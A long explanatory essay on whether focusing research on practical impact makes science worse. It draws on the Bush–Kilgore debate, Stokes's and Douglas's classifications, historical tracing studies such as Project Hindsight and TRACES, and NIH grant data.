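# Does focusing on impact make scientific research worse?

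## What does it mean to focus on impact, and what would count as worse research?

Impact is the effect of research on the world outside research, such as a drug, a safer machine or a changed policy. Scientists and funders have long disagreed about whether research should aim at it. Many scientists hold that research aimed at useful results is worse science, and less useful in the end, than curiosity-driven research, where researchers pick questions to understand something and nobody requires a use. Funders and research managers often assume the opposite.

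The argument took its modern form in Washington in the 1940s. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, wanted the government to plan its research around social purposes such as aid to small business, pollution control and cheap rural electricity (Kevles, *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, 1995). Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, sent Kilgore a letter of objections and then wrote a rival plan, *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945). Bush argued that scientific progress on a broad front results from "the free play of free intellects" working on subjects of their own choice. After nearly five years, Congress settled the matter with a compromise between the two camps, the 1950 law that created the National Science Foundation (NSF), which still funds much of America's university science (Blevins, *NSF and Postwar US Science*, 2025).

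Both men wanted impact. Bush's office had spent almost half a billion dollars on wartime contracts, and the work it coordinated produced radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb. Bush credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in time, though he added that the government had not dictated how anyone should do the work. He rejected political direction of basic research, but for a practical reason. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and thought industry would stagnate without it. Much of the fight in Congress was about other things, such as patent rights, the social sciences and who would control the new agency.

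The debate continues. In May 2026 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began a public campaign for long-horizon, curiosity-driven science, which its communications chief explains in MIT's *3Q*. Two months later the White House science director, Kratsios (2026), urged the government in *Science: A New Golden Age* to set clear scientific goals and also asked for curiosity-driven institutes. The question also matters to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Many people enter that field to prevent harm, so they have a direct stake in whether such an aim makes their research worse.

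### Five things people mean by it

"Focusing on impact" can mean at least five different things, and any one of them could damage research even if the others don't.

The mildest form of focusing on impact is the researcher's own motive. A chemist who picks a problem because the answer would help patients is focusing on impact, even if the funding has no conditions and nobody is waiting for a result. Any harm to the research would come from what the chemist overlooks. They may ignore an odd reading because it has no bearing on the treatment they hope to find.

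A funder's choice of topic is separate from a researcher's motives. Targeted funding is money that a funder sets aside for a topic or problem it names; with open funding, researchers propose their own questions. Targeting could go wrong if the funder chooses a bad topic, such as one where the tools for progress do not yet exist, however curious the researchers are. But a funder's practical purpose need not affect how the research is done. In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes recounts that a *Fortune* reporter went to a meeting of the American Physical Society in 1948 and found that the Office of Naval Research had supported 80 per cent of the papers. The physicists had their own reasons for doing the work, apart from the Navy's reasons for funding it, and according to Kevles the military listened to what leading academic scientists thought worth studying.

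Focusing on impact can also mean demanding deliverables on a short schedule. Bush wrote that basic research "ceases to be basic if immediate results are expected on short-term support". But a practical purpose doesn't require a short schedule, since a mission to cure a disease may run for decades, while a grant for pure curiosity may come up for renewal in three years. Kratsios complains that American academic funding as a whole relies too heavily on short grants for single projects, which affects curiosity-driven work as much as any other.

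"Focusing on impact" can also mean working on problems that everyone thinks are important. These problems need not have a practical use. A famous conjecture can attract a crowd of mathematicians even if none of them expects an application. The risks then come from the crowd, because people rush to be first and some lack the training. Someone working alone on a practical problem that nobody else has noticed faces neither risk.

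Finally, a funder or a government may require researchers to prove their impact, whether in grant applications or in national assessments of universities. The likely damage is that researchers exaggerate their impact or drift towards questions whose benefits are quick and easy to document. Researchers with no practical aim may be affected most. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2026) objects in *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model* that researchers who simply want to study some phenomenon have to make tenuous promises about how their work will benefit society.

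A single grant programme often combines a named topic, a two-year deadline and a form about the research's benefits, so it is easy to blame the wrong one for worse research. If the deadline does the damage, the remedy would be longer grants rather than a different topic.

### Why "basic" and "applied" are not opposites

Much of the argument relies on a picture of research as a line, with basic research at one end and applied research at the other, so that any step towards use is a step away from understanding. Bush encouraged this picture when he wrote that "basic research is performed without thought of practical ends". Stokes points out that many later readers took this remark as a definition, although Bush defined basic research by its search for general laws. In the related "linear model", discoveries flow one way, from basic research to applied research, then to development and finally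 to production.

Louis Pasteur belongs at both ends of the line. He wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level in order to deal with diseased silkworms, anthrax in sheep and cattle, cholera in chickens, rabies in people, and spoiled milk, wine and vinegar. Placing him at the midpoint would wrongly suggest that he pursued each aim only halfway. Stokes therefore folded the line at its middle to make two axes, one for whether research seeks fundamental understanding and the other for whether it has a use in view. Both are matters of degree, but treating each as a yes-or-no question gives four cells.

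| | No use in view | A use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research: Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom | Use-inspired basic research: Pasteur on microbes |
| **Does not seek it** | No agreed name: birdwatching | Pure applied research: Thomas Edison on electric light |

Stokes did not name the fourth cell and said only that it "is not empty". The birdwatching example comes from the University of Notre Dame's *Pasteur's Quadrant*, a short account of the book in which he developed the scheme.

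Two of Stokes's stories show what the second axis adds. Edison once heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an effect he could not explain, wrote it in his notebook and went on with the lamp. Stokes, crediting the economist Nathan Rosenberg, suggests that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to consider what the effect implied. Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured and worked out their physics. That work earned him a Nobel Prize and laid the basis for patents that protected the company's market for years. Both men worked close to a product, but only Langmuir stopped to ask why, so a practical setting alone cannot explain what Edison missed. These are two hand-picked cases, and Edison did achieve his practical goal.

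In Stokes's four-cell scheme, comparing "curiosity" with "impact" could mean comparing Bohr with Edison or Bohr with Pasteur, and there is no reason to expect the same answer from both. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* stresses that Stokes never called Pasteur's cell better than the others or asked governments to favour it. One weakness of his scheme is that it sorts research by what inspired it, which may differ between the people involved. A physicist funded by the Navy in 1948 could have belonged in Bohr's cell while the officer who signed the contract was thinking about submarines.

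Douglas gets around that difficulty by sorting research according to who sets the goal and who may judge the result. She proposes six types:

- Mission-directed research aims to solve a stated practical problem, usually one that a government agency has named. It succeeds if it solves the problem or finds that the facts rule a solution out.
- Engaged public research also has a practical aim, but scientists settle that aim together with a patient group or a local community, whose verdict then counts.
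- Private-interest research serves a commercial purpose, and companies should mostly pay for it.
- Regulatory research produces the evidence of safety and efficacy that an agency needs before it approves a drug or a pesticide.
- Big Science infrastructure covers particle colliders, large telescopes and shared databases.
- Curiosity-based research, in her wording, pursues a subject in order to push science forward.

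Each type of research would have its own funding and its own test of success. She wants a lottery among all competent proposals for curiosity-based work, because she thinks reviewers can't predict which will turn out best. Mission-directed work would be judged only by whether it served the mission. Her example is a project on ecological management at military bases. The Defense Department stopped funding one line of it once the findings no longer helped with decisions about land, although the science was still interesting. Her scheme is clearer than Stokes's about obligations, but it has no separate place for use-inspired basic research, so Pasteur would have had to declare in advance whether his main aim was to solve the silkworm problem or to understand microbes.

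In September 2026, *Issues in Science and Technology*, which had published the essay, printed a friendly reply titled *What Kind of Research Do You Do?* Its one serious reservation is that careers depend on universities as well as funders. If tenure committees keep counting journal articles and grant totals, a young researcher who spends years building trust with a community will still hurt their career, whatever label the grant carries. The objection applies beyond Douglas's scheme, because it means that a funder can change its stated aim while barely changing researchers' incentives.

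### Three senses of "worse"

Research can be worse because it is less original, adding little to what people already know. It can also be less careful, with too few subjects, no proper control group, or an analysis chosen after the results were in. Or it can turn out to be less useful.

Research often has some of the qualities of originality, rigor and usefulness without having all three. A trial of an old drug at a new dose is hardly original, but it may be flawless and may save lives. A startling claim from a sloppy experiment is original and wrong. The astronomers who produced an image of a massive black hole did original and painstaking work that may never have a practical use. So a focus on impact could make the same project worse in one sense but not in another, and someone who cares mainly about sick people might gladly accept less originality in exchange for a treatment.

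The usual complaints also concern different qualities of research. Bush's case was mostly about usefulness in the long run. The worry about crowded, famous problems is mostly about how carefully the work is done, and the complaint that targeted money produces dull science is about originality.

Focusing on impact is different from having a financial interest in a particular result. Douglas notes that more than twenty years of detailed examinations have found a persistent bias towards the funder in the studies that companies run to win approval for their own products. A company with a finished drug to sell wants a particular answer, which gives it a motive to bend the result. A health agency that wants a drug which works also has a practical aim, but it has every reason to want the true answer, even when it is disappointing.

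### What the measures count, and what they miss

None of the three senses is easy to measure. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, finds that science has no widely accepted, rigorous measure of the quality of its output. Studies of research therefore rely on indirect measures, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

The most common measure of impact is citation impact, the number of later papers that refer to a given paper. It is easy to obtain and available for millions of papers. But researchers may cite a paper because it contains a handy method, reviews a field, or seems mistaken to them, and each citation counts the same. Large fields also generate more citations than small ones. Douglas says that publication and citation counts may mean something inside science without reflecting any value to society.

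Counting hit papers solves part of the problem. A hit paper is among the most cited in its field and year, often the top 5 or top 1 per cent, so a mathematics paper is compared only with other mathematics papers from the same year. The measure also fits the common belief that a small share of papers provides most of the value. But it still measures attention, and papers on fashionable topics have more people to cite them, so it favours problems that are already widely considered important. A very original paper on a neglected subject may take years to reach the cut-off, or never reach it.

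Some researchers have tried to measure originality more directly with a "disruption" index, which checks whether later papers cite a work alone or also cite the older studies it built on. If later papers stop citing the older studies, the work has presumably replaced them. What the index measures is disputed. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, passes on warnings against trusting any single number, and the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's Law).

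The standard proxy for a paper's usefulness is a patent that cites it, because the citation links laboratory research to a company. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) reports that more than 40 per cent of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, lead to work that a private-sector patent cites. But the measure has large gaps. Nobody patents a changed policy, few people patent a better way of running a hospital ward, and many patents never become products. Usefulness can also take a long time to show. The groundwork for Gleevec, a very effective leukaemia drug, included grants from the 1960s on the genetics of cancer, and an evaluator who looked for patents ten years later would have found little. It also included grants from the 1980s to study vascular disease. A funder who judged those grants by what they did for blood vessels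 would have missed this spillover, a result that proves useful outside the area the work was funded for.

Experts can also score quality directly instead of relying on counts. They read the work and grade it, or use a checklist to check, for example, whether a trial assigned patients at random. This is the only one of the usual measures that assesses how carefully the research was done. But it is slow and expensive, graders disagree, and they may favor familiar names and ideas. They also can't predict how valuable the work will prove over thirty years.

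Which research looks worse can depend on the measure. In *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants funded by National Institutes of Health*, Zheng, Hutchins and colleagues (2026) found that NIH grants to universities did better on papers and citations, while research by the agency's own staff translated more effectively into clinical impact.

### Selection effects

Even with a perfect measure, two groups of projects may have different results for reasons unrelated to how anyone ran them. One such reason is a selection effect, which is a difference in results that comes from who or what somebody chose rather than how they treated it.

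Suppose 200 researchers each write one paper. Half are strong and have a 20 per cent chance of producing a hit; the other half are average and have a 5 per cent chance. Their source of funding doesn't affect these odds. An open fund with a great reputation attracts 80 of the strong researchers and 20 of the average ones, and a targeted fund gets the rest. The open fund can then expect 17 hits, 16 from its strong researchers and 1 from its average ones. The targeted fund can expect 8, with 4 from each group. Open funding looks more than twice as good, but the whole gap comes from who applied.

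The comparison can even make a policy that improves the work of everyone it funds look like a failure. Suppose the targeted fund raises its strong researchers' chance of a hit to 25 per cent and its average researchers' chance to 10 per cent. Its total rises to 5 plus 8, or 13, which is still below the open fund's 17.

The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, if a mission with a large budget hires the best people, or if a funder reserves targeted money for problems that have already defeated everyone else. To avoid this, a study has to compare similar cases, for example by following the same scientists before and after their funding changes, or by comparing applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely lost. The best method is to assign funding at random. Azoulay and Li urge funders to compare the people they support with a control group and to consider randomised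 experiments. A lottery like the one Douglas proposes would also create such an experiment, since only luck would separate winners from losers.

Stories about great discoveries have a different selection problem, because people choose them for how they ended. Azoulay and Li discuss Gleevec alongside the RSA method of encryption, which grew out of a general NSF grant in theoretical computer science, but they add that many other projects funded by the same agencies failed outright or brought only small gains. Supporters of public science can point to the Golden Goose Awards, which celebrate odd-looking research that paid off, while critics can point to reports on waste. Douglas says that both kinds of anecdote "hardly count as evidence of anything". That is true for success rates, because nobody has counted the projects that appear on neither list.

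## Have breakthroughs come from curiosity or from practical missions?

Famous discoveries prove little about where breakthroughs usually come from. In the 1960s and 1970s, three teams studied the question more systematically, each tracing a set of useful advances back to the research they depended on and counting how much of that research was basic or undirected. Their results differed widely, mostly because of how they counted. One team put the share below 1 per cent, while the other two put it at about 70 and 62 per cent.

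### Working backwards from useful things

The Pentagon was the first to study this question. It had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and some people suggested it could save money by relying on research funded by NASA and the NSF. In July 1965 Harold Brown, the Defense Department's head of research, ordered a study of what the Pentagon's spending had produced. The full account is *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

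Teams of the department's own scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems, including the Minuteman missile, a torpedo, two sea mines and a transport aircraft. They compared each weapon with the older one it replaced and looked for science or technology that the older one lacked. Then they asked the engineers who had given them each idea, and put the same question to that person, until they reached whoever started it. They called each step an "event", meaning a new idea plus the work that first tested it. They traced ideas back no further than 1945, and each team had about three months. They documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a longer search would have found.

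About 91 per cent of the events were technological, such as the first demonstration that a device could do a particular job. The rest were scientific, but in 98 per cent of those the scientist was mainly responding to a practical problem. Undirected research, done chiefly to extend knowledge, produced less than 0.5 per cent of all events.

Recent science had usually helped by explaining something that engineers were already using. For example, radar operators struggled to get information out of their signals, and work on that problem led to a theory of filtering and then to better radars. Noisy torpedo propellers led to studies of cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water. Recent science had offered engineers a fundamentally new way to reach a goal in only two cases: the transistor and its solid-state relatives, and the thermal battery. The Office of the Director of Defense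 Research and Engineering also found that some of the most productive programmes combined very specific goals for the equipment with freedom to try several approaches.

According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, an early draft of these findings described the contribution of recent undirected science as very small, and the authors rewrote that section after the NSF and the White House science office expressed concern.

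The NSF then paid for its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), which the IIT Research Institute in Chicago published in 1968. TRACES covered five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic ferrites used in early computer memories, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them. The study had no limit on how far back it could go, and its earliest events date from the 1850s. The ferrite history starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, passes through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and reaches a commercial product in the early 1950s. About 70 per cent of the events it identified across the five innovations were "non-mission" research, most of it done decades before the product appeared.

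In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied the same idea to medicine, with support from the NIH's heart and lung institute. They asked doctors to vote on the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease and took the top ten, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of about 140 consultants, they picked 529 articles, of any age, that they judged essential to those advances. They classed 62 per cent of these as basic research and reported that 41 per cent had no clinical orientation at the time.

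Their paper featured in political debate for a long time. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) say in *From Bedside to Bench* that people often cited its arguments to support more funding for basic biomedical research, but they do not say the paper caused the increases that followed. In Britain, research council spending on basic research rose from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99.

Richard Smith of the *British Medical Journal* argued in 1987 that Comroe and Dripps's study was itself unscientific and called for bigger and better ones. Grant and his co-authors responded by trying to repeat it for neonatal intensive care, the treatment of very sick or premature newborns. They concluded that the method, as described, was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

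So they developed a different method. They surveyed experts to choose the five most important advances in newborn care, then used publication databases to describe the research underneath them. About 17 years back, between 2 and 21 per cent of that research was basic, depending on the advance. They warned readers not to over-interpret the result, because the new method also had serious limitations. Their figure shows how much the answer can change with the method, but it doesn't correct the 62 per cent, because it comes from another field and covers a much shorter period.

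### Why the answers are so far apart

| Study | Starting point | How far back | What counted as basic or undirected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapon systems | To 1945 | Research to extend knowledge, outside any mission agency's coordinated programme | Under 0.5% of events |
| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | No limit | Research done for understanding, without special regard for its application | About 70% of events |
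| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | No limit | Research that tried to explain a mechanism, even in patients | 62% of key articles |
| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in newborn care | About 17 years | Research sorted with publication data | 2–21% |

The Pentagon study may have undercounted basic research because it looked back only 20 years, and basic research tends to come early. The Pentagon's researchers acknowledged that every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the weapons, if counted, would far outnumber the recent contributions they had identified. They also wrote that undirected science had been of immense value over 50 years or more. Undirected research that did reach a weapon could take 20 years or longer to get there, compared with a median of nine years for directed basic research.

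The TRACES figures allow a rough test of how much the window matters. Twenty years before the innovations appeared, 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened, against 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. In a set of 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, a study of only the last 20 years would find 21 of the non-mission events. It would also find about 19 of the other 30, if they followed the mission-oriented pattern. The non-mission share would drop from 70 per cent to just over half, which is still far above the Pentagon's figure, so the window can't explain the whole difference.

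Definitions matter at least as much. The filtering theory that grew out of radar, for example, was directed research in the Pentagon's scheme because it began with a practical problem. Under Comroe and Dripps's rule, work of this kind would count as basic because it tried to explain why something happened. In TRACES, the classification could have depended on who made it, since a separate team sorted the events for each innovation. TRACES also reserved "mission-oriented" for research tied to a specific application, so a team that read this strictly could have classified the work of a scientist with a general practical aim as non-mission.

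Stokes's problem recurs here, because some studies count use-inspired basic research like Pasteur's as curiosity-driven and others count it as mission-driven. In Comroe and Dripps's study, 62 per cent of the key articles were classed as basic and only 41 per cent lacked a clinical orientation, so at least 21 per cent were both basic and clinically oriented. That is at least a third of the basic articles. Since 59 per cent of the key articles had a clinical orientation, the same paper could be cited for the opposite side if the question is whether researchers had medicine in mind.

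The choice of what to trace also affected the result. Hindsight looked for differences between a weapon and its predecessor, so it left out anything the two had in common. Moving from one version of the Minuteman to the next mostly required solving engineering problems, and 60 per cent of the events for the later version happened after its development had begun. TRACES chose products with no close predecessor, where more of the underlying science was likely to be new as well. Both choices are reasonable, but Hindsight's is better suited to studying how to improve an existing machine over ten years, and TRACES's to studying where new kinds of machine come from.

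The count also gave every event equal weight, whether it was a new way of shaping metal or the invention of the transistor. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that when basic science did contribute to a weapon, its value was comparatively great. A count of events doesn't capture that difference, and nobody has found an agreed way to compare the value of an improved torpedo part with that of a transistor.

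Each sponsor got a result that suited it. The Pentagon learned that the money it directed had been well spent, and the NSF learned that the kind of research it funded was the main source of innovation. Reasonable choices about dates and labels were enough to produce either answer, without any cheating. The records were also uneven. The team that studied the later Minuteman noted that companies were happy to supply evidence of their contributions, while government laboratories often had fewer records, less time and less reason to do so.

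### Following the citations

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles instead of a handpicked list of advances. They measured how many citations separate each article from the nearest patent, and each patent from the nearest article. An article that a patent cites directly is at distance 1. If that article cites an older one that no patent cites, the older one is at distance 2, and so on. Likewise, a patent that cites an article is at distance 1, and a patent that reaches an article only through another patent is at distance 2.

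"The Dual Frontier" (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) found that 80 per cent of articles with at least one citation connect to a later patent through a chain of citations, and that 61 per cent of patents connect back to an earlier article. These chains are typically two to four citations long. So most research that other researchers use has some path to an invention, but usually through other work. Counting only direct patent citations would miss most of these connections.

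Although the 80 per cent figure is good evidence that science and invention are connected, it is only weak evidence that any particular article mattered. If every article cites 30 others, following citations back three steps from a single article could lead to as many as 27,000. With millions of patents as starting points, it would be surprising if most of the literature weren't linked to at least one. A citation may also acknowledge work that the inventor never needed.

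Their other main result bears more directly on whether practical relevance makes research worse. Articles at distance 1, meaning those cited directly by a patent, had more citation impact within science than articles further away. Patents that cited articles directly also did better than other patents. This counts against the view that research close to practical use tends to be poor science. It doesn't show that aiming at use improves research, because inventors may simply notice the articles that are already famous. Citations also don't show why the research was done, since a biologist who never thought about a product can write an article that ends up at distance 1.

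### Swimming algae and wartime radar

Two cases show what each kind of research contributes. The Nobel Assembly's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026* (2026) honours Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel for discoveries about "light-gated ion channels and optogenetics". Optogenetics is a method for controlling nerve cells with light. According to the assembly's press release, quoted in Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026), Hegemann and Nagel discovered a protein in a single-celled alga, and Deisseroth turned it into a switch for nerve cells.

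Hegemann wanted to know how a green alga swims towards light without a brain. He suspected that its light sensor was also an ion channel, a pore that lets charged particles through the cell's outer membrane. He and Nagel identified the proteins responsible, channelrhodopsins, which open when blue light hits them. They also found that other cells became sensitive to light when given the gene. Both men are former Max Planck researchers, according to Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Congratulations to Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel on the 2026 Nobel Prize* (2026).

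Deisseroth, a psychiatrist as well as a neuroscientist, wanted to control nerve cells. His team put the gene into nerve cells from rats and showed in 2005 that flashes of blue light could trigger signals with millisecond precision. Two years later the method worked in the brains of living mice. Neuroscientists, who had long been able to watch which parts of a brain became active, could now switch on chosen cells and see what changed.

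A brain research programme in 1990 would very probably not have paid for work on how algae swim, so in that sense the case is a clear example of spillover. But the alga researchers also saw a practical use for what they found. In their 2003 paper on the protein, Nagel, Hegemann and their colleagues pointed out that it could serve as a tool for changing the voltage of animal cells with light. Once the protein was known, several people could see what to do with it, and it took people with a definite purpose to make it work in neurons. Deisseroth was one of them, and at about the same time Zhuo-Hua Pan at Wayne State University was putting the same gene into the retinas of blind animals in the hope of restoring sight.

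Optogenetics has so far mostly benefited other scientists. It has transformed experiments on the brain, but its direct use in patients is still at an early stage.

Bush's wartime agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, instead started with what the armed forces urgently needed and gave contracts to the universities and companies most likely to deliver it. If directed research uses up old ideas without creating new ones, the places that did this work should have gained little from it after 1945.

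Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat tested this in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They used patents from the office's contracts to measure how heavily it had funded each technology in each US county, then compared patenting in heavily and lightly funded places before and after the war. The heavily funded places pulled ahead and stayed ahead until at least the 1970s, and they also gained more high-technology firms and jobs. Gross and Sampat attribute this mainly to inventors and firms attracting one another once a cluster exists. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the technologies the office had funded.

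This is better evidence than a story about radar, because it includes places that received little money. But the office sent its contracts to strong laboratories. Comparing the results with the years before the war removes some of that selection effect, but it can't rule out that invention in those places was about to surge anyway. The study also measures where people invented things, so it doesn't show what the same money would have produced if scientists had spent it on questions of their own.

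The office also built on many earlier discoveries. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found the first chemical evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, before anyone had a bomb project. Alexander Fleming had noticed penicillin in 1928. Howard Florey, who led the Oxford team that turned it into a drug, later said that he and his colleagues had begun the work as an interesting scientific exercise, with no thought of suffering humanity. But the cavity magnetron, which made compact and powerful radar sets possible, came from physicists in Birmingham who were working for the British navy.

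Bush thought the country was "living on our fat" because the war had pulled scientists away from fundamental problems. A mission can do this for a few years with little visible harm, but it may lead to fewer discoveries much later. Yet wartime work also helped basic science, including through two advances the military had not set out to make. Edward Purcell worked on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then helped to discover nuclear magnetic resonance, which chemists now use to work out the structure of molecules. Charles Townes designed radar systems at Bell Labs, and his knowledge of microwaves led him to the maser, the forerunner of the laser.

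### The projects nobody traced

All the tracing studies start from something that worked. They can show that an advance drew on curiosity-driven research, and how long that research took to be used. But they are no better than the Golden Goose stories at showing how often such research leads to something useful.

In a 1967 article, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the Pentagon's Hindsight study, attributed 0.3 per cent of events to undirected science. That could be a good or a poor return, depending on how much of the money undirected science received. If it received 0.1 per cent, its share of events was three times its share of the funding, but if it received 3 per cent, its share of events was only a tenth of its share of the funding. The same arithmetic applies to the 70 per cent in TRACES. Without knowing how much research of each kind people did, a reader can't tell whether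 one kind led to more events because it was more productive or because there was more of it.

Hindsight did compare results with spending in one respect. The Defense Department had paid for about $10 billion of the $16 billion that Hindsight counted, yet its money had supported, directly or indirectly, 95 per cent of the new knowledge in its weapons. Hindsight cited this as a reason to keep funding research. But the other $6 billion came from industry and other agencies, which had their own purposes, so we would expect their research to be less suited to the Pentagon's weapons.

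Project Hindsight considered studying failures but decided against it, partly because it was hard to define one. Its example was Navaho, an Air Force missile that never entered service but was one of the most prolific sources of technology for other weapons. An experiment that disproves an idea can also be just as useful as one that confirms it. These are fair points, but failures still need to be counted, even if counting them is difficult. The problem remained nearly forty years later. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) drew on a new round of Hindsight studies that covered the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, all of which had reached full production.

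Even with a count of failures, tracing would show only that an advance used a piece of research, not that the advance would have failed without it. If Deisseroth had worked on something else, Pan or another scientist would probably have put the algal protein into nerve cells within a few years. It is less clear who would have found the protein if Hegemann had lost interest in algae. A funder needs to know what would be lost if it withdrew its money, and a history of what happened provides only limited evidence of that.

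To compare success rates, someone has to start with the grants and follow all of them forward, including the ones that produced nothing.

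## Does targeted funding produce less than open funding?

The NIH has funded both open and targeted research for decades, and its public records link grants to the resulting papers. It is one of the few funders whose grants anyone can trace to their results, including the grants that failed. Researchers using these records find little difference in how often the two kinds of grant lead to something a company uses. They also find that naming a topic does not keep research on that topic, and that moving scientists to a new topic is expensive.

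### Two routes to a grant

Most of the NIH's 27 institutes and centres cover a disease or a part of the body, and Congress gives each its own budget. Ordinarily, scientists can propose any project that fits the agency's broad aim of improving health. A standing committee of specialists scores the applications, and each institute funds the best-scoring ones in order until its money runs out.

On the other route, one or more institutes publish a "request for applications", which describes a fairly narrow area and sets money aside for it. The NIH convenes a special panel to judge the applications. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) reports that these requests accounted for 2 per cent of NIH grants in 1985 and over 25 per cent by 2015. Their share of the money rose from 5 to 33 per cent. The NIH also encourages work on particular subjects in less restrictive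 ways. In *Advancing “Science of Science” Research*, for example, it names a subject on which it would like applications, and each institute decides whether to set money aside for it.

For *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers asked NIH staff where the requests come from. Some begin in Congress, whose members ask for work on particular diseases when they pass the agency's budget, often after lobbying by patient groups. Others begin with NIH staff who notice that nobody holds a grant in some area. Thomas Insel, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said that his institute used requests partly to open up neglected fields and partly to support risky science that might do badly in ordinary review. Requests that start in Congress tend to become broader by the time NIH issues them. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus,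 but the request that covered a Zika vaccine also invited work on many other emerging viruses and on drug-resistant bacteria.

The NIH records can only show what happens when a funder with a practical mission also names the problem. They can't show whether pure curiosity beats a practical mission, because scientists on the ordinary route are still applying to a health agency. Selection also affects the comparison, since the NIH often requests research in areas that scientists have avoided. Targeted grants could look worse because those areas are hard, or better because nobody has made the easy discoveries yet.

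### Which grants lead to patents

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Li, Azoulay and Sampat looked for links between patents and 365,380 grants, almost all of those the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. For 8.4 per cent of grants, the funded scientists patented something themselves, which American law requires their university to report. More often, a company's patent cited an article that the grant had paid for. By this measure, 31 per cent of grants contributed to a private patent, and 5 per cent to a patent on a drug that reached the market.

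The 31 per cent is lower than the figure of more than 40 per cent that Azoulay and Li gave five years later, probably in part because many of the grants were recent. The share of grants with a patent keeps rising for decades after an award.

There is no agreed definition of applied research, so they tried several and compared the grants on each side.

| What made a grant "applied" | Share of all grants | How often private patents cited the work |
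|---|---|---|
| Its summary named a disease | 50% | 35%, against 30% for other grants |
| Its summary concerned human beings | 49% | Almost identical to other grants |
| It answered an NIH request | 24% | Similar to other grants |

They also sorted the grants that named no disease by the organism studied, from viruses up to people. Scientists often choose simple organisms to study basic biology, with no treatment in mind. Private patents cited research on these organisms almost as often as research on more complex animals.

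The results for marketed drugs were slightly different, with a small lead for grants that answered a request. Grants that named no disease took longer to contribute to a drug patent than grants that named one, but they kept contributing after the others had levelled off, and the two groups ended up about even.

Li and colleagues found that basic research was nearly as productive as applied research, which should surprise people who doubt that it produces useful results. But they found little evidence for the claim, which Bush's admirers tend to make, that basic research was much more productive over those decades. They suggested that the distinction between basic and applied research may not be much use for deciding what to fund.

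Patent applicants cite research partly for legal reasons, and may cite research they didn't use. Counting patent citations also misses what scientists pass on in person, for instance by training students who later join a drug company. These problems probably affect both kinds of grant.

The count also leaves out the indirect links that Ahmadpoor and Jones traced. This gap is more likely to undercount basic research, because a discovery about yeast may well pass through several other articles before it reaches a company. The near-equal rates could therefore hide an advantage for basic grants, or for requested grants if those went to harder problems. But the figures do rule out a large and obvious penalty for answering a request.

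### Research that leaves its category

Bush had a different objection to targeting. He wrote that discoveries important to medicine had often come from "remote and unexpected sources", so a government that concentrated on one disease might miss the research that would cure it. NIH leaders have used the argument ever since. In 1997 the agency's director, Harold Varmus, faced complaints that its spending did not match the harm each disease caused. He replied that research aimed in one direction often brings benefits in another.

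Aslan and colleagues measured how often that happens. Since 2008 the NIH, at the request of Congress, has labelled its grants with categories such as particular diseases or fields of research. There are now 293 categories, and a typical grant has about six. The NIH does not label the papers that come out of the grants, so the team trained software on the summaries of labelled grants and used it to apply the same labels to the papers. Their data covered about 91,000 grants and 1.25 million pairs of a grant and one of its papers.

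Seventy per cent of papers had at least one unexpected label, meaning one that the grant did not have. Some labels were nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", and the figure fell to 58 per cent after the team merged similar ones.

If the software assigned the wrong disease to a grant or paper, the error could look like an unexpected finding. To check its labels, two experts assigned diseases to a small sample of grants and papers without knowing which belonged together. Of the 38 usable pairs, the software had marked 19 as containing an unexpected disease, and the experts agreed on 18 of them. They also found a mismatch in 4 of the 19 pairs where the software had found none. When the team randomly removed unexpected labels in proportion to the software's known error rate, the 70 per cent figure fell only to 66.

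Even so, these figures overstate how far research strays from its funded subject. If a grant labelled "diabetes" and "obesity" produces a paper with those two labels and "kidney disease", the paper counts among the 70 per cent even though it is still about diabetes. Only 13 per cent of papers had no label in common with their grant. Supporters of Bush can therefore cite the majority of papers that cover something the grant did not mention, while patient groups can cite the nearly nine in ten that stay at least partly on the subject.

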